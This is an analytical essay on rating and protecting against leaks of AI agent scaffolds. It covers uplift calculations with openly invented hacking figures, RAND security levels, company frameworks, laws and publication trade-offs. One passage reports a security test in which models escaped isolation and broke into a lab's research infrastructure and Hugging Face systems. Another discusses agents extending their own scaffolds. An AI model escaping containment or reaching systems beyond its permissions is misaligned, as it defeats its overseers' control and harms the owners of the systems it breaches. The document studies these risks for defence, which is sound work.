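A developer can test how long a stolen copy of its scaffold would stay useful. It could run its internal hacking scaffold from a year ago with today's best open-weight model and compare it with the best free scaffold available now. If the old version no longer has a useful lead, a copy stolen then would have lost its value within the year. If it is still well ahead, a year of improvements in free software and models has not replaced whatever makes it work. The developer can then add the old version's parts to the free scaffold one at a time to find out which ones still give an advantage.

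## Rating the severity of a leak and choosing the protection

A developer can combine the transfer test, the refitting budget and the three-run tool test into one estimate of marginal uplift. For a model r that the thief can use,

marginal uplift = score(r, h*) − score(r, f*)

Here h* is the leaked scaffold after the thief has replaced any tools they can't reach and refitted it to r. The scaffold f* is the best one the thief could get without the leak, refitted on the same budget. If the thief would choose a different model for each scaffold, the developer should instead compare the best score the thief could get with each.

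The severity of a leak depends on the success rate an attacker reaches as well as on the uplift. Rises from 2% to 12% and from 45% to 55% are both ten points but may have very different consequences. The developer therefore also needs a danger threshold, the success rate on a dangerous task above which it would regard an attacker's agent as a serious threat. The threshold is a judgement about harm, and the developer should set it before seeing any scores.

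### Two invented cases

Suppose the task is to break into practice copies of company networks without human help, and the developer has set the threshold at 50%. It tests two of its scaffolds, one for general coding and one that its security team built for this work. All the figures are invented:

| What the developer tests | General coding scaffold | Specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Its own model, with every tool connected | 68% | 80% |
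| Best open-weight model, scaffold unchanged, controlled tools missing | 25% | 30% |
| The same, with free substitutes for the tools | 28% | 41% |
| The same, after $5,000 of refitting | 32% | 58% |
| Same open-weight model in the best free scaffold, after $5,000 of refitting | 30% | 30% |
| Marginal uplift | 2 points | 28 points |

A developer who tested only its own model would rate both leaks as serious, even though the thief gets almost nothing from the general scaffold. On Liu and Han's figures, it would take nearly 2,800 tasks to detect a 2-point difference reliably, so in practice the developer would find no difference. Leaking the general scaffold might still embarrass the company and expose its safety checks.

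The specialised scaffold takes the open-weight model from well below the threshold to above it, but nearly all of that uplift appears only after the thief has adapted the scaffold. Unchanged and without its tools, the specialised scaffold does no better than the free one, so a developer who tested only that version would wrongly call the leak harmless.

With about 15 tasks, the developer could detect an uplift of 28 points but couldn't confirm that the thief has passed 50%. If the measured score is 58%, the developer would need about 150 tasks for a 95% confidence interval to exclude 50%. With fewer practice networks, it is safer to assume that the thief has crossed the threshold, because underrating this leak would do more harm than overprotecting the scaffold.

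The number of people who get the scaffold also matters. If 1,000 people each use the general scaffold on ten networks, its 2 points of uplift means 200 extra break-ins. If five people each use the specialised scaffold on ten networks, its 28 points of uplift means 14. The general leak leads to more extra break-ins, but its users could get the same 200 by attacking about 7% more networks with free software, provided they don't care which networks they enter.

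Any such rating goes out of date. If a new open-weight model reached 52% in the best free scaffold, attackers would cross the threshold without a leak, and an earlier theft would have given the thief a head start. With the new model, though, the specialised scaffold might still score well above the free one.

### Four thefts

A thief may get the scaffold, the weights of the developer's model, or both. This table continues the example with the specialised scaffold:

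| What the thief has | Success rate | Same thief without the theft | Who can still shut the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen scaffold, rented model | 64% | 48% | The model's provider |
| Stolen scaffold, open-weight model | 58% | 30% | Nobody |
| Stolen weights, free scaffold | 66% | 30% | Nobody |
| Stolen weights and stolen scaffold | 76% | 30% | Nobody |

The rented model may be stronger than any the thief can download, but the thief can reach 64% with it only until the provider notices and closes the account. An open-weight model scores a few points lower, but the thief can run it privately and make as many attempts as they can pay for.

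An attacker who steals the weights can cross the threshold by combining them with a free scaffold. The weights also help with every other task the model can do, whereas the specialised scaffold helps with only one.

The gains from stealing the scaffold and the weights overlap. The scaffold adds 28 points for a thief with an open-weight model but only 10 for one who already has the stolen weights. With other numbers, stealing both could add more than the two separate gains combined, especially if the developer trained the model to work in that scaffold.

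Binding a scaffold to its model offers no protection when a thief steals both, because binding hinders only a thief who has to use a different model. Only the lack of a separately stored helper model could still hinder a thief who has both.

An attacker who steals a model's weights will most likely steal the scaffold too. Anyone skilled enough to take closely guarded weights could usually take the scaffold, since copies of it are kept on laptops and in code repositories. A developer estimating the harm from stolen weights should therefore test them in its own best scaffold, not a free one.

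### RAND's five levels

RAND's insight security levels (ISLs) match protective measures to the attacker that a developer wants to keep out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe each class of attacker by the people, time and money behind one operation:

| Level | Attackers | Size of one operation | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders on key devices and the network |
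| ISL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Access by job role, encrypted disks, need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices or removable storage |
| ISL4 | Leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, two-person access, remote work only from approved places |
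| ISL5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated and shielded buildings, vetted staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Insiders are in the third class because they start with access, although they have far less money than a syndicate. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and those that RAND recommended for weights at the same level. RAND says only that an ISL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of these operations.

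From ISL3 upwards, protection relies mainly on compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate them with a fictional Dr. Chen, who prepares training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different data. At ISL2, someone who takes over her account gets her team's files and anything the other team has sent her. At ISL3, she receives only a cleaned-up summary, through a channel that logs the transfer and raises an alert for unusual requests.

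At ISL4, two people have to approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. The other team's files use separate encryption keys, so an attacker with full control of her team's servers would still learn nothing about the recipe. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the other team.

A scaffold fits this scheme fairly well, because most colleagues need to run it but not read it. Its developers can offer it as an internal service that accepts a task and returns a result. One ISL3 measure is to assemble sensitive material only when a job needs it, which would suit a scaffold whose value lies in a few pages of expert procedure. The service could load those pages at the start of each job and leave no copy on anyone's laptop.

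Other measures fit badly. ISL4 bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, which would be a loss for a team that builds agents. But the ban has a purpose, since an assistant with broad access to a company's code may show protected material to people who aren't cleared for it. Agents can also get past barriers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a security test in which the company's models escaped their isolation and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A developer that tests a hacking scaffold should therefore treat the agent itself as a possible source of a leak.

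### How much weight the levels can bear

The levels draw on the judgement of 20 experts, ten of whom attended RAND's workshop in person while the other ten contributed remotely. The experts rated how feasible 44 methods of theft would be for each class of attacker, and how well the defences would work. The researchers subtracted one kind of rating from the other to find levels that looked too weak or too strong, then adjusted the measures. They also collected comments on a draft.

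This is a reasonable way to build a checklist, but it doesn't measure how often each level would stop a theft. The study involved no trial attacks on a company working at any of the levels. Most participants worked in security, and only one specialized in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group was better suited to questions about break-ins than to questions about which techniques are worth stealing.

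The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, on the need for compartments and on the danger from people. They rated several attack methods as feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords or misconfigured systems and tricking employees. The Claude Code leak came from a configuration error and required no attacker. Developers should automate their release checks before they consider shielded buildings.

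The experts disagreed about physical protection. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential against states. They also argued over measures that slow research down. Both sides agreed that strong security is effective but expensive, and differed on when a company's secrets justify the cost.

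### Weights at level 4 and techniques at level 2

A company can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

For an ordinary scaffold, the uplift calculation supports the same conclusion. The general coding scaffold in the example added 2 points, and the stolen weights added 36. A scaffold is also harder to protect than weights, because more people need to read it. To protect a scaffold at level 4, a company would have to restrict where its engineers work, which devices they carry, how they travel and what they publish. Level 2 requires little that a well-run software company doesn't already do. If level 4 protection keeps the weights safe, a thief can't get both the weights and the scaffold, even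 if the scaffold is easy to copy.

A scaffold should get a higher security level when it enables a model that thieves can obtain to cross a danger threshold, or when it regularly completes dangerous tasks that free scaffolds never complete. RAND takes no position on which techniques deserve which level, so the developer has to decide how much to raise it.

Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, suits the specialised scaffold in the example because criminal groups would probably gain most from finished hacking software. A leading intelligence agency could probably build something similar, so a stolen copy might save it time without giving it a new ability. Level 4 makes sense if even that agency would gain something it couldn't easily produce, such as laboratory procedures based on unpublished experiments, or if it might pass the scaffold on to less capable groups.

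The developer can move only the parts of the codebase that produce the uplift. If tests of the separate parts show that the uplift comes from a memory of past attacks and a list of checks, those can go into a level 3 compartment while the loop, the user interface and the ordinary tools stay at level 2. This also makes the restrictions easier on the engineers, because most of them never need the protected parts.

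Timing is harder because a scaffold's rating can change on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, while level 4 requires building work and staff screening that a company can't arrange quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need the higher levels to start preparing early. A developer caught unprepared can still delete spare copies, remove people's access, or take the scaffold offline until it has better protection.

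### What company frameworks and laws cover

The leading AI companies publish frameworks for assessing and limiting severe risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If the frameworks overlook scaffolds, laws modelled on them may too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) lists four capability thresholds. For three of them, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor "theft of model weights" will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For two of those three, Anthropic expects this to require security at roughly RAND's level 4. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. The policy doesn't list scaffolds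 among the things to protect, but one passage could still cover a dangerous internal scaffold, because in it Anthropic asks developers to consider what malicious employees could do with internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public products.

Anthropic's security practice may cover more than that wording does. Its page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to restrict employees' access to training techniques and to monitor access to both weights and "high value IP". A valuable scaffold would count as high value IP. In May 2025, however, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop, partly on the grounds that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model. That reasoning doesn't apply to scaffolds, because many more employees can usually copy one.

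OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to treating an agent as a whole. It covers any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. The framework could therefore cover a powerful new scaffold even without a new model, although OpenAI decides what counts as a substantial advance.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rates the model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the company's framework because, "with the right tools and access", Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Although OpenAI assigns this rating to the model, it depends closely on the surrounding software because it describes what Astra can do inside a capable scaffold.

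These rules may change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, still organizes the company's safeguards by the stages of a model's life, from research through internal use to public release, and a new scaffold for an existing model doesn't start a new stage.

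Legal requirements also focus more on weights than on scaffolds. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights but has no matching requirement for scaffolds. Developers must publish a new report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, but they decide what counts as substantial and explain how they make that decision.

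Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its detailed security measures also concentrate on unreleased model parameters. It goes further on reassessment, listing access to additional tools as an example of a change that can require an updated risk report. A new scaffold that connects a model to such tools could therefore require an update even without retraining.

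### Whether a new scaffold calls for a new assessment

Under most frameworks, developers already test models in good scaffolds. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) accepts this but criticises the timing of the tests. It argues that developers mostly reassess a model after training events, such as the end of a training run, so a scaffold that improves between assessments can go unexamined.

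Their argument concerns agents that repeatedly revise their own work. Let V be the quality of the work on a scale from 0 to 1, V₀ its starting value and ηₜ the gain in round t. The gains can't add up to more than the room that is left:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.4 can gain only 0.6 before it reaches the maximum of 1. If it gained at least 0.05 in every round, it would get there after 12 rounds, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. If the agent can make only certain kinds of change, it will level off even sooner, at a ceiling B below 1.

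Rewriting the scaffold may raise B without changing the model. For instance, an agent may be unable to tell whether its repairs work because one test fails at random. If it writes a small program that isolates the faulty test and keeps that program for later rounds, it can then check its repairs. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that unchanged weights don't guarantee steady behaviour, and that auditors should track whether an agent is extending its own scaffold. However, they assume that each model has some final limit that no scaffold can raise.

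Their data don't test this idea. They had agents revise solutions to 55 coding tasks, and with Claude Sonnet the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But the agents stopped working on a task once they had solved it, so later rounds covered fewer, harder tasks. In real projects, AI-assisted programmers also changed less code as a session went on, but so did programmers before AI tools existed.

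Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better experiment but did not run it. It would keep the model fixed and give it progressively richer scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. If each step let the agent solve tasks it had never solved in many tries, the scaffold would have expanded the range of tasks the agent can solve.

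*Elicitation or Expansion?* had already done something similar. Its rewritten scaffolds extended what a fixed model could do on AppWorld, but they hardly did so on the hardest HotpotQA questions.

A defender of the current frameworks can reply that developers change scaffolds constantly and that most changes do nothing. The 35 releases of Qwen Code did not significantly improve the number of tasks solved, and a full safety assessment of each would have wasted much expert time. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues concede that their check would raise false alarms, because an agent can keep extending its scaffold while its gains shrink. On this view, it is enough to test at regular intervals with the best available scaffold and leave a margin for later improvements.

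The reply is stronger against Anthropic's current policy than Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge. The trigger they cite, a fourfold increase in effective computing power, now appears only in the policy's record of past changes. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has trained anything. It publishes extra reports when a new model is significantly more capable or more dangerous, but a new scaffold alone isn't a listed trigger. Each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic introduced a scaffold just after one report's cut-off date, about seven months could pass before the next report covered it.

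Seven months may be acceptable for slow improvement, but it is too long for a specialised scaffold that someone could steal in the first week. A developer can close most of the gap with little effort by running a fixed set of dangerous tasks whenever a scaffold gains a new tool, a lasting memory or the ability to write its own tools. The set must be large enough to reveal a ten-point jump in the score. A full assessment would follow only if the score jumped or the agent began to solve tasks it had failed many times before.

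A developer needs to review its leak rating separately whenever a stronger open-weight model or free scaffold is released, even if its own scaffold hasn't changed.

### Secrecy or publication

Keeping a scaffold secret has downsides that the uplift calculation leaves out. If a hacking scaffold were public, defenders could use it to find flaws in their own systems, and researchers could check how well it works and whether it is safe. OpenAI argues that recent advances give defenders a brief advantage, and that defenders should get advanced AI before offensive capabilities become widely available. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it highly contested whether society gains when a broad improvement in AI spreads, and think the answer may change as new capabilities emerge.

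For the general coding scaffold in the example, the case for publication is strong. Customers could inspect the safety checks and build on the code, and attackers would gain at most about 2 points. The company might still want to keep the scaffold from competitors, which is a commercial reason for secrecy rather than a security one.

Published scaffolds also help with safety testing, because outsiders can't repeat a company's test if the company ran it in a secret scaffold. The UK's AISI publishes Inspect, a framework for evaluating models that includes a ready-made agent. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that Inspect stores a scaffold's components and tool list in versioned files, so an auditor can list them and see what has changed.

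The specialised scaffold is a harder case because publication would help both attackers and defenders. With it, attackers using an open-weight model would succeed 58% of the time instead of 30%. If defenders also used it to find and repair flaws, they would have to prevent about 48% of those successful attacks just to bring the rate back to 30% (58 × 0.52 ≈ 30). This is a lot to expect when many organisations take weeks to install repairs and an attacker can use the scaffold on the day it appears.

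The developer could instead keep the scaffold private and run it for vetted defenders. If the defenders repaired the flaws behind even a quarter of the attacks, attackers with free scaffolds would succeed about 22% of the time, less often than under either full secrecy or publication. The calculation assumes that each repair hinders both groups of attackers equally, which is only roughly true. But it shows that defenders can get much of the benefit without the developer publishing the scaffold.

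Vetting would still leave out some defenders, such as a small hospital without the staff to apply or a government that won't show its code to a foreign company. The developer can help both by running the scaffold on widely used software and reporting the vulnerabilities it finds to the maintainers, whose fixes then benefit everyone who installs them.

A developer that is unsure should start with private access, because it can publish later but can't withdraw a scaffold that people have already copied. It can reconsider each time it repeats the uplift calculation. Once free scaffolds do nearly as well on the dangerous tasks, publishing adds little risk because attackers can already use the free ones.
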